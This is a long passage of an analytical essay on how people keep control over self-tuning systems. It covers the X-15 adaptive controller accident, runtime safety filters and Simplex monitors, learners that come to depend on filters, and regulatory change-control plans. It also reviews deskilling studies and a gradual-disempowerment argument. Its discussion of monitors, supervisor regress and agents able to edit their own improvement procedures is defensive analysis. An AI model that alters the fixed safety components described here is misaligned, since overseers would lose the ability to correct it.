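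That system was Honeywell's MH-96. It adjusted the gain, which determines how far the control surfaces move in response to a given difference between the rotation the pilot wants and the rotation the sensors measure. In thin air the surfaces have little effect and the gain has to be high. In thick air the same gain would make the aircraft shake. The other two X-15s used gains that the pilot selected, while the MH-96 kept searching for the highest gain the aircraft could tolerate. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, write its rule as

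y = |filtered control signal| − k

The MH-96 used a filter to pick out oscillation at the frequencies where instability first appears. It raised the gain when this oscillation was below a fixed limit and lowered the gain when it was above. People had chosen the limit, which was the largest oscillation the designers would accept, and had also set a maximum and a minimum gain.

The X-15's adaptive flight control system worked well for years. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that it flew 65 times with only two lasting failures that affected its performance, and that it handled better than the fixed-gain system outside the atmosphere and during reentry. But the control surfaces could move at no more than 26 degrees per second. When large commands called for faster movement, the electronics saturated and hid the small oscillations that should have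 lowered the gain, so the gain rose instead. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so saturation in one could leave the pilot without control of the other.

Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct the last flight to the second:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The X-15 drops from a B-52 at 45,000 feet |
| 10:31:07 | Arcing in the motor of an experimental probe disturbs the aircraft's electrical system, and continues until 10:33:53 |
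| 10:31:28 | Adams reports computer and instrument malfunction lights |
| 10:31:40 | A planned wing-rocking manoeuvre goes too far, and the nose begins to drift to the right |
| 10:32:51 | Ground control reports a peak altitude of about 261,000 feet |
| 10:33:05 | Adams switches to manual control of the steering rockets but leaves the MH-96 on |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an inverted dive |
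| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 drives the control surfaces back and forth at full speed |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

Investigators disagree about how much of this to blame on the adaptive system. Dydek and colleagues give it a large share of the blame. To represent the electrical fault, they simulated the flight with one control surface 80% less effective, and the simulated aircraft drifted, dived, spun and oscillated much as the real one had. They conclude that the MH-96 could not find adequate gains once the aircraft no longer matched its design. A modern adaptive controller, which took the limits of the control surfaces into account, completed the same simulated flight safely. But the 80% loss was an assumption, and they worked without recorded flight data from the accident. Their simulated aircraft also never recovered from its spin, whereas Adams did recover from the real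 one.

Barshi and colleagues put more weight on people and on the rest of the aircraft. Nobody had tested the probe's motor for high-altitude conditions. The pilot's main instrument had two modes that were easy to confuse, and Adams probably read it as if it were in the other mode. Ground control had several signs of trouble but told Adams he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported the spin. Barshi and colleagues believe he would very likely have survived if ground control had ended the mission in time. The original accident board had speculated that Adams was disoriented, but they found no evidence that disorientation affected him during the climb or the experiments.

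They do blame the MH-96 for the last seventeen seconds, saying that its oscillations tore the aircraft apart. NASA's 1971 report gives a slightly different account, in which the saturated system could no longer damp the motions left over from the spin, and these grew too violent for the structure. In both accounts, the MH-96 prevented a recovery. The evidence that it caused the spin is much weaker. Orr, one of the later investigators, told NASA (2015) that engineers had considered the oscillation harmless within its own subsystem, and that it caused an accident only in combination with other failures.

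The MH-96's fixed limits applied to its gain, not to the aircraft's motion. The maximum gain suited thin air. In an earlier loss of roll control, NASA found the gain at that maximum, which was within the limits but far above what the aircraft could tolerate at lower altitudes. Similarly, a shop that keeps its fraud cut-off between 50 and 90 knows roughly what the cut-off will be, but not how many honest customers it will turn away.

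A human override existed too. Adams was supposed to switch off the MH-96 when he took manual control, and Barshi and colleagues think this would probably have prevented the oscillations. He seems to have forgotten when his workload was extremely high. Google's operators have a similar switch, but they have longer to remember it because a building usually warms up over minutes. NASA did not give up on adaptive control after the accident. According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, a control system planned for its Space Launch System rocket borrows ideas from the X-15.

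### What a proof leaves out

A runtime filter would have bounded the aircraft's motion directly, but it would have needed an accurate model of the aircraft and reliable measurements. Hobbs and colleagues warn that safety guarantees no longer hold when a real machine differs significantly from its model. If rain adds 0.2 to the tank's level every minute and the model leaves it out, the tank will overflow even though the filter has shut the valve. If the sensor reads 0.6 too low, the filter will allow a true level of 10.6. Luo and colleagues found that temperature sensors in their buildings drifted over time and then jumped when someone recalibrated them. Engineers can allow for such errors by setting the limit lower, but this reduces performance further.

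*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes how small fluctuations near the boundary can switch a filter's constraint on and off rapidly. This chattering makes the machine's movements jerky and wears out its motors. The paper also notes that constructing a valid barrier function for a complicated machine with limited motors is still an open problem, and that conflicting constraints can leave a filter with no solution, as happened with the building managers' lists.

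They prefer Simplex for these reasons, but if engineers underestimate the set of states from which the backup can recover, the monitor switches too early and the machine spends much of its time under the slower controller. Jäger and colleagues lessen this problem by using several backups and calculating where each can recover under current conditions. Their monitor kept a path-following robot safe while a neural network steered it. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between control actions.

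By late 2026, enforcing a limit on a small, well-understood machine takes very little computing time. Knowing what the limit should be is harder when a machine has to interpret a street or a crowd. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend Simplex as the last line of defence for vehicles and drones that use large general-purpose AI models. They would let those models interpret scenes and suggest plans, but not control the machine directly. A monitor can keep a car away from pedestrians only if another part of the system has correctly identified them. Zheng and colleagues list writing specifications as a research problem, along with the accuracy of the simplified descriptions of the world that monitors rely on.

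### Learners that come to depend on the filter

A learner that trains behind a filter may never find out which of its actions were dangerous. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested this by training 880 learned controllers in simulation. They varied the type of filter, the learning algorithm, the penalty for triggering the filter and whether the learner received information about the corrected action. They repeated each combination with ten random seeds, then ran every finished controller 100 times, both with and without the filter. A controller that does well with the filter and badly without it has come to depend on it.

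Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training a system with a filter always carries a risk that the system will come to depend on it. Simplex filters with a safe set worked out in advance interfered least with learning. A well-designed reward was essential with every filter. When they tried to reproduce earlier studies of safe learning methods, almost all of the reported improvements disappeared under a fair comparison.

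Phan and colleagues show one way dependence can arise. They trained controllers to balance a simulated pendulum and used a filter to replace every action from which the backup could not recover. In one version, the learning algorithm received the replacement as if the learner had chosen it. The finished controllers proposed unrecoverable actions in every test run, from 1,000 different starting positions. In the other version, the algorithm received the original action with a heavy penalty, and the finished controllers proposed no unrecoverable actions. The difference held for both learning algorithms they tried, though they tested only one simple machine. The risk therefore seems to depend a good deal on what the learner receives when the filter replaces an action.

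A learner's dependence on the filter does no harm as long as the filter works. It can do harm when a sensor drifts or the model is wrong, because the only other protection would have been the learner's own ability to avoid unsafe actions. Hobbs and colleagues say that a runtime filter should add to people's confidence in a controller, not replace it.

### Pressure to widen the limits

Someone still has to set the limits, and most of the pressure on that person is to loosen them. A limit that is too tight soon leads to lost savings or an empty list of permissible actions, while one that is too loose may go unnoticed until a machine breaks. In the cooling trials, the researchers regularly looked for actions taken under Trane's hand-written rules that the learned controller was not allowed to take, which is a good way to find limits that are too tight. Each relaxation was probably sensible,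 since the same actions had caused no trouble under the hand-written rules. But a building manager who agrees to one such request after another may end up with limits that nobody would have proposed at the start. These requests can be hard to refuse because the person asking can cite a percentage of energy saved, while the manager can usually cite only a problem that has not happened yet.

Gamble and Gao write that Google's operators keep full control of the operating boundaries. In the same article, published when the software had been in direct control for only months, they also write that Google will widen those boundaries as the technology matures, to save more energy.

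## The view that people keep control by approving in advance how the system may change

Google promised to widen the boundaries of its cooling software as the technology matures, but did not say what evidence would justify each step. On a third view of control, people should settle that before the system runs, by approving a change plan and its tests. The system can then change freely within the plan. The online shop, for instance, could let its fraud model retrain every month and move its cut-off anywhere between 50 and 90. A new version would replace the old one only if it caught at least 75% of the fraud in a test set and blocked no more than 2% of the honest payments.

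A plan can cover changes that a fixed limit misses. The 2% test limits how many honest customers the shop turns away, at least on the test set, while the range for the cut-off does not. The managers also examine one document instead of a new cut-off every month.

### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a well-developed version of this idea. A manufacturer ordinarily needs a new authorisation before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which is awkward for software that its maker could improve every few months. Under a law of December 2022, the manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device and later make the changes in the plan without returning to the agency. The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued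 it in August 2025. A plan has three parts, illustrated here with an invented alarm for intensive care patients:

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer sets out | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes it intends to make | Retrain the alarm model every quarter and reset its threshold |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release each change | Test on 2,000 new patients; release only if the model catches at least 95% of emergencies, with fewer false alarms than the authorised version |
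| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls those risks | Fewer false alarms, but a risk of missed emergencies, which the 95% test addresses |

If the first retrained version catches 96% of emergencies and gives 10% fewer false alarms, the manufacturer can release it without asking the FDA. If the next version catches 94%, the manufacturer can't release it, however few false alarms it gives. The manufacturer would also need a new authorisation for software that predicts emergencies fifteen minutes ahead, because the plan covered only the detection of emergencies already under way.

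The FDA authorised an early plan of this kind in February 2020, for Caption Guidance, software that coaches people with little ultrasound training to capture images of the heart. The software estimates image quality as the operator moves the probe and saves a clip once the quality is high enough. A later version might therefore accept an image that an earlier one would have rejected, and a manufacturer should test this kind of change before release.

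The guidance covers both automatic changes by the software and changes by a company's engineers. But a model that learns from every case, like Amazon's fraud system, has no finished version to test before release, so its plan has to rely on frequent checks while it runs and a way to return to an earlier state.

### The EU's rule on substantial modification

The European Union's AI Act applies the same idea to many more products, with less detail. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight.

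Many self-tuning systems fall outside these rules. The Act exempts software for detecting financial fraud from its category for credit scoring, so the shop's model would probably not count as high-risk. According to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), software that times the doors of a lift may count as a safety component because a malfunction could injure someone, but a smart thermostat would not if its failure caused only discomfort or a higher bill.

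For high-risk systems, Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification. The definition, which applies to changes made after a system is on the market or in use, comes down to

substantial = unplanned AND (affects compliance OR alters the intended purpose)

where "unplanned" means that the provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment. After a substantial modification, the system counts as a new one and needs a new assessment. That need not mean starting from nothing. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the information-systems professor Daniel Schnurr, notes that under the EU's general guide to product rules, companies need not repeat tests on aspects of a product that the change did not affect.

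Article 43(4) applies this to systems that keep learning. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the provider must have assessed the changes at that point. Saying only that the model "may improve over time" would therefore hardly be enough. CERRE reads the exemption as covering only changes that stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

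A system can follow its plan at every step and still drift in a harmful direction, because it learns from the results of its own decisions. Suppose hiring software retrains each year on records of the people the company hired. Those records don't show how rejected applicants would have done, so an early mistake about one group can persist or grow. Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and to take measures against any such feedback loops. A plan that tests only overall accuracy would not meet this requirement, since accuracy among the people hired could rise while the bias got worse.

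The EU scheme also differs from the FDA's in who approves the plan. For most uses in Annex III, including hiring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so a European regulator may not see the plan until something has gone wrong. The FDA's reviewers can refuse a vague plan before the device goes on sale.

### When the European rules will apply

None of these duties yet applies to the systems they were written for. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them after a political agreement in May. Its preamble gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. The regulation became law on 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules for Annex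 III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

According to the compliance-software company Modulos, a high-risk system on the market before the new dates is exempt from the obligations until its design changes significantly, although public authorities must make their systems comply by August 2030. A vendor could sell a self-tuning hiring tool in November 2027 and let it adjust itself for years without meeting the obligations, as long as nobody considered those adjustments a significant change in design.

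The European Commission must also issue guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification, but the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 96* sets no deadline. Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) reports that, in January 2026, the Commission planned to develop guidance on a range of practical questions during the year. The guidelines on substantial modification appear not to have been published by late November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was then seeking comments on a template for assessing effects on fundamental rights.

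CERRE suggests borrowing a method from the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. Under the Commission's draft guidance on that law, the questions are whether a software update opens new ways to attack a product, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. The Commission adopted a final version on 27 July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). These questions would have to be adapted for a hiring tool, where the risk is an unfair rejection rather than a break-in.

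### Models in American banks

American bank regulators leave most of the planning to the banks. On 17 April 2026, three agencies issued new guidance (SR 26-2) to replace SR 11-7, the standard reference since 2011. The guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes how a bank should validate a model, generally before first use, and then monitor whether it still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. It also calls for review throughout the model's life by experts who are independent enough to object and senior enough to get changes made.

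Under SR 26-2, recalibration is a response to bad news. If a model's results keep falling outside the performance thresholds the bank has set, the bank should consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding it. This assumes that somebody looks at the results and then decides. A self-tuning model recalibrates whether or not anything has gone wrong, perhaps every night, and the guidance has no separate procedure for approving a range of such changes in advance. A bank could write one into its own policies, since the agencies recommend a monitoring plan with procedures for responding to problems. They also say that the frequency of validation should vary with the frequency and scope of changes to the model. (Regulators approve the models that set collateral in financial markets under separate rules.)

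The definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rule-based processes that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A rule that holds every transfer above $10,000 for review is therefore outside the guidance, while a complex statistical system that sets the amount from past losses would probably be inside it. This distinction makes sense if the worry is unnoticed change. But the agencies also exclude generative and agentic AI, which they call "novel and rapidly evolving", and an agent that can rewrite its own instructions may change more freely than any credit model. The agencies expect banks to choose suitable controls for excluded systems. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's version of the guidance, says the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

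The agencies also cannot enforce the guidance itself. A bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for ignoring it, although the agencies may still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. A bank's approval of a change plan is therefore an internal decision, and its value depends largely on whether the people who object to a model can stop it.

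### A cut-off lowered on a settings screen

CERRE applies the European rules to several hypothetical cases, two of which pose particular problems for advance approval. In one, a retailer buys software that ranks job applicants, which the vendor has assessed for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's personnel department later uses the vendor's settings screen to change the weights in the score and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The risks may have changed even though nobody has altered the code or the training data.

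A cut-off can affect fairness even if the scores stay the same. Suppose 400 women and 400 men apply, with these invented results:

| | Cut-off 70 | Cut-off 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Women shortlisted | 40 | 120 |
| Men shortlisted | 80 | 160 |
| Women's chance of being shortlisted, relative to men's | 50% | 75% |

Here the lower cut-off narrows the gap, though with different scores it could widen the gap instead. A manager who raised the cut-off again in a busy year would widen the gap. Software that moved the cut-off weekly to keep the shortlist at a fixed length would change the gap every week.

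CERRE leaves open whether the retailer's change is a substantial modification and asks the Commission to answer that question. The vendor can argue that it foresaw the change, because it built the settings screen, but offering a setting is different from testing it. If the vendor tested cut-offs from 65 to 75, it has grounds for saying that the assessment covers 70, but no grounds for saying that it covers 60. A plan that listed the tested range would settle most such disputes, and the settings screen could refuse values outside that range.

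A customer who makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the duty to assess it. Under the 2026 amendments, the original vendor must then help, for example by supplying technical documentation and describing known ways the system fails. A personnel manager who moves a slider in the software is unlikely to know that this could make the retailer legally responsible for it.

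### An approved update that upsets another system

The other case involves a hospital that uses linked AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System C monitors patients on the ward afterwards and sets its alert thresholds according to A's risk class. The thresholds are tighter for high-risk patients and looser for low-risk patients, to spare nurses needless alarms. A's vendor recalibrates its model on a larger, more recent group of patients. The update makes A more accurate for elderly people, and a change plan covers the update. C may now perform worse, although nobody has changed it.

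For example, using invented numbers, suppose the hospital treats a predicted risk above 10% as high. Before the update, A puts an 80-year-old patient's risk at 12%. After the update, A puts it at 8%, which is more accurate, and the patient moves into the low-risk class. C alerts nurses when a high-risk patient's blood oxygen falls below 94%, but waits until it falls below 90% for a low-risk patient. If this patient's oxygen falls to 92%, C would have alerted the nurses before the update but now does not. C's vendor had tested the 90% threshold on a low-risk class that contained few people of that age.

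A's vendor kept to its plan, and the update passed its tests. But the plan covered only A's accuracy, and the patient's safety also depended on what C did with A's output. Similarly, the X-15's motion exceeded its limits even though the gain stayed within its own. Only the hospital knows how the systems are connected, and it may not have the data or expertise to test them together.

The approval can be widened to cover linked systems. Arthur Cox, a law firm, reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification treat linked systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. That principle determines whether the strict rules apply, but does not yet specify who must reassess the whole when one part changes. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies ask banks to consider the combined risk from models that depend on one another, which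 is closer to what the hospital needs. A's plan could require its vendor to warn users before changing the distribution of scores, and C's could require a new test whenever its inputs shift by more than a stated amount. CERRE points out that the AI Act largely does not address how companies in such a chain should notify one another.

Both cases are hypothetical, so they show that the rules have gaps but not how often such cases occur. The hospital case is the more serious objection because no plan for a single system can fix its problem, whereas a longer list of permitted settings would largely fix the retailer's.

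### How broad a plan should be

A vendor that describes more changes in its initial assessment will need fewer new assessments later. CERRE calls this a strategic choice because it also determines how much of the burden falls on others in the chain. Vendors may be tempted to describe almost any future version of the product and attach tests that almost any version would pass. People would then have formally approved changes they knew little about. The FDA guards against this by asking for a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. Vendors of hiring software in Europe are less constrained because they mostly assess themselves, though a regulator could later reject their reading of the plan.

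Defenders of broad plans reply that narrow ones leave models outdated. If every retraining needs a new assessment, a vendor will retrain less often, and customers will go on using a model that fits last year's applicants or fraud. Dasari's simulations of drift suggest that the harm can be large. CERRE therefore recommends keeping routine updates outside the rules on substantial modification. Companies that build such systems, including Apple and Microsoft, supported or contributed to the series in which CERRE's paper appeared. They would benefit from that recommendation, though the argument about outdated models holds regardless.

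Small updates can still add up to a large change. If the test allows each version of the shop's fraud model to catch one percentage point less fraud than the version before it, ten updates can lower the rate from 85% to 75% without any of them failing. CERRE suggests periodically reviewing whether small updates together amount to a substantial modification, but acknowledges that this would add to companies' costs. A cheaper safeguard is to compare every version with the one people originally approved. With the same one-point allowance, the rate could then never fall below 84%.

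Even that safeguard can keep the worse model in service when conditions change. Suppose thieves switch methods and the approved version now catches only 55% of fraud. A retrained version catches 70% but fails the shop's 75% test, so the old version stays. The people who wrote the test assumed that the old version would remain a safe choice. A good plan therefore also specifies what happens when both versions fail and names the person who has to decide.

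## The view that control becomes nominal once configuration is delegated

Whoever has to decide what to do when both versions of a fraud model fail needs to understand the model, the thieves and the shop's customers. On the fourth view, that person probably won't, because delegation removes the work through which people come to understand such things. The argument has five steps:

1. To control a system, people need to know how it behaves, and to know it soon enough to act.
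2. They gain and keep that knowledge largely by setting the system and correcting it.
3. When software takes over the settings, people stop doing that work.
4. Those who formally hold authority then approve settings that they can no longer judge.
5. Going back becomes too costly, because nobody can run the system by hand any more.

If all five are true, the shop's managers have control in name only. They still have an off switch, a range for the cut-off and a change plan, but they can't tell when to use the switch, whether the range is sensible or whether the plan tests the right things. The argument also bears on the other three views, because someone has to choose the objective, set the limits and approve the plan.

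### Machines that act before people understand them

The first step goes back at least to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But he argued that understanding a machine may take longer than the machine takes to finish its task, so human criticism may be "ineffective until long after it is relevant".

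Wiener's main example was a program that played checkers. It weighted factors such as the number of pieces gained or lost, and periodically stopped to work out from past games which weights were associated with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Amazon's fraud software adjusts the weights of its risk models in a broadly similar way.

Wiener argued that being able to stop a machine is not enough if people lack the information to know when to stop it. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before the owner learned that production should have stopped six months earlier. The information arrives too late even though nothing in the example happens especially fast. The same is true when a shop hears about missed fraud weeks afterwards.

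Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, disagreed with Wiener. In a September 1960 passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he argued that a machine's apparent intentions are those of its programmer, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. This is close to the view that people keep control by choosing the objective. But Samuel's argument about where a machine's purposes come from doesn't address Wiener's concern about how long people need to see what those purposes lead to, since even a programmer who wrote every rule in a checkers program can lose to it.

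The speed argument leads to pessimism only if there is also reason to think that people will get worse at judging whether a machine's purpose is the one they want. Wiener himself advised people to be quite sure that it is before starting a machine they cannot interrupt.

### Skills that fade without practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist who wrote about the operators of industrial plants, pointed out that automation leaves people to check that the automatic system is working and to take over when it is not.

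An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. This skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. That operator will also have to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Knowledge of how the process behaves fades too, and Bainbridge argued that it develops only through use and feedback, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Some people were already concerned that automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire the same skills. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) raises the same concern about people who use AI agents for tasks they have not yet mastered.

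Watching is no easier, because people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making them keep a log does not help much, because they can write down numbers without noticing what the numbers are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank has a slow leak, the controller opens the inlet valve a little further each day, and the level looks normal until the valve is fully open.

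Plants install computers because computers can make some decisions faster than people and take more into account. The operator therefore cannot check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. If the plant automated the decision because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear how far the operator's judgement of the results can be trusted. Bainbridge concluded that an operator monitoring the computer has "an impossible task".

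*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of experiments, found that people become complacent about automation when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention. A merchant who also has to deal with orders, returns and suppliers is in a similar position.

### Recent studies of AI and skill

The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark possible growths on the screen during an examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. From late 2021 the centres used the software on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without the software in the three months before the centres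 introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones.

Something other than lost skill may explain part of this drop. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, and younger patients have fewer adenomas, although a drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the result "a contested first signal" and adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. Workload is one possible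 cause, since the study included 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those done with and without the software.

A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The figures are the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

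| | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only statistically significant change was the rise among less experienced doctors while they had the software. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss may have been temporary, because that study measured unaided work while the doctors were still using the software on other days. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the software, so they may not have relied on it much.

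A temporary loss of skill would count against the fifth step, because people could recover their skills after switching the software off. That helps less in an emergency, because a self-tuning system usually runs until it fails, and whoever takes over has had no time to regain their skills, as was the case for the Polish doctors.

Randomised experiments give clearer evidence, though mostly about learning rather than long-held skills. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems. Just over half could use an AI assistant for some of the problems and could get a solution by typing "answer?". This group did worse and was less persistent than the others on the problems that everyone had to solve unaided.

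*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews more such work. Shen and Tamkin found that software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and did not finish significantly faster. Across trials with 1,222 participants, people who had received help later did worse without it, by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. But in an experiment with 211 people, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, with the largest gains among people who had used it to explain concepts. Participants chose how to use the assistants, so the differences between types of use may partly reflect differences between the people. Still, the effect seems to depend on whether people go on doing the thinking,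 and software that moves a cut-off from 66 to 58 gives its users a solution rather than a hint.

People may also fail to notice the loss. In an experiment with logic puzzles, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found that people's results with AI overstated how well they would do once it was gone. A manager who judges a fraud team by its results with the software could easily overestimate how well the team would do without it.

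None of these studies tested people who configure thresholds. The findings make it plausible that such people lose knowledge when they stop configuring, but they do not show how much or how fast.

### Small delegations and the cost of going back

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on human work and thought. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content. As AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence weaken, and people could end up unable to direct the institutions they live under. This can happen without any AI system seizing power, even while every system follows the goals people gave it.

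Two of the mechanisms that Kulveit and colleagues describe apply directly to configuration. Companies that give up strict human oversight would probably outcompete those that keep it. Once people expect software to take over a task, firms and workers also stop investing in the skill, which makes the software more necessary. Oversight boards could remain without having much real control, and their reviews might themselves depend on more AI.

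Maintaining the skill costs money. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) points out that keeping a worker engaged builds skill but lowers output now if the worker performs worse than the AI. Suppose the shop lets an analyst set the cut-off by hand for five weeks a year, and each of those weeks costs 1,000 more in fraud and lost sales. The shop pays 5,000 a year for an ability it may never need, and a competitor can save that money.

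How soon a return becomes impractical depends on the skill. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), which models irreversible dependence on AI, fitted rates of forgetting to data from four fields and found that they differed by a factor of about 25. Motor skills such as flying faded slowly, while what students had recently learned for an exam faded fast. Expertise in setting thresholds could lie anywhere in that range. One of the four rates also rests on the disputed Polish figures.

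The fifth step is the least well supported. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is theoretical and concerns AI that can replace people in almost every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. Google's data centre operators could return to their older cooling rules at any time, but those rules may not suit the building in ten years if nobody keeps them up to date.

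### Who tunes the supervisor?

An obvious remedy for inattentive people is a second program that supervises the first. Suppose the shop adds one that freezes the cut-off whenever the share of blocked payments exceeds twice its usual level. Someone has to choose the multiple and how many weeks of data define the usual level. If software sets these values as well, that software needs supervision too, and so on. Bainbridge raised the same problem about plants monitored by an alarm system, asking who notices when the alarm system fails.

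Wiener had described a similar series of levels in chess. A player needs tactics, a strategy, a way of choosing between strategies, and a view of how much of the past is still relevant to that choice. Each level requires a longer record than the one below it, and Wiener thought it futile to look for the best policy at every level. In the shop, a week of payments may be enough to judge a cut-off, but judging the rule that moves the cut-off takes many weeks. Judging a method for choosing such rules could take years, and by then the thieves will have changed how they operate.

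Extra levels of supervision do help if their mistakes are unrelated. If two supervisors each miss 10% of the tuner's failures independently, only 1% get past both. If both rely on the same late fraud reports, they will tend to miss the same failures, and the share that gets past both could be close to 10%.

The regress can also end in a simple, fixed component. Bainbridge mentions simple hardware interlocks, and recommends automatic shutdown where stopping is easy and cheap. Failures that unfold within seconds require a reliable automatic response. If none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, people should not build the plant. The shop could use one line of code that resets the cut-off to 80 whenever it falls below 50. An engineer can test that line completely, and it needs no tuning.

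This is a good answer to the regress, provided that the self-tuning part cannot alter the component, which is harder to ensure with agents that edit their own improvement procedure. It only partly answers the loss of knowledge, because someone still has to know whether 80 is a safe value to return to after three years of new kinds of fraud.

### Whether skill can move to a higher level

Defenders of delegation can point to compilers, which translate more readable code into the machine instructions that early programmers wrote by hand. Most programmers today could not write those instructions themselves, but few people would say that they have lost control of their programs. Wiener expected that for a long time there would be some level at which the brain was better than the machine, though that level "may shift upwards and upwards". Configurers who no longer choose cut-offs might likewise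 become better at choosing costs, limits and tests.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that the calculator automated arithmetic but left people to decide when and how to use it, whereas AI can increasingly do both. The comparison with compilers has another weakness, which does not depend on how capable AI becomes. A compiler follows a specification, so the same code should do the same thing next week, and a programmer can usually trace a mistake to a line of code. A self-tuning system with the same objective may act differently by then because the data have changed.

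People also have to practise the higher skill to acquire it. Autopilot's engineers practised it when they chose the system's weights, but a merchant who picks one of three options on a screen does not. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly each shift, or giving them a simulator. Similarly, the shop could have an analyst choose cut-offs for last month's payments and compare the results with the software's. Bainbridge noted that operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training of this kind, because they so rarely have to intervene.

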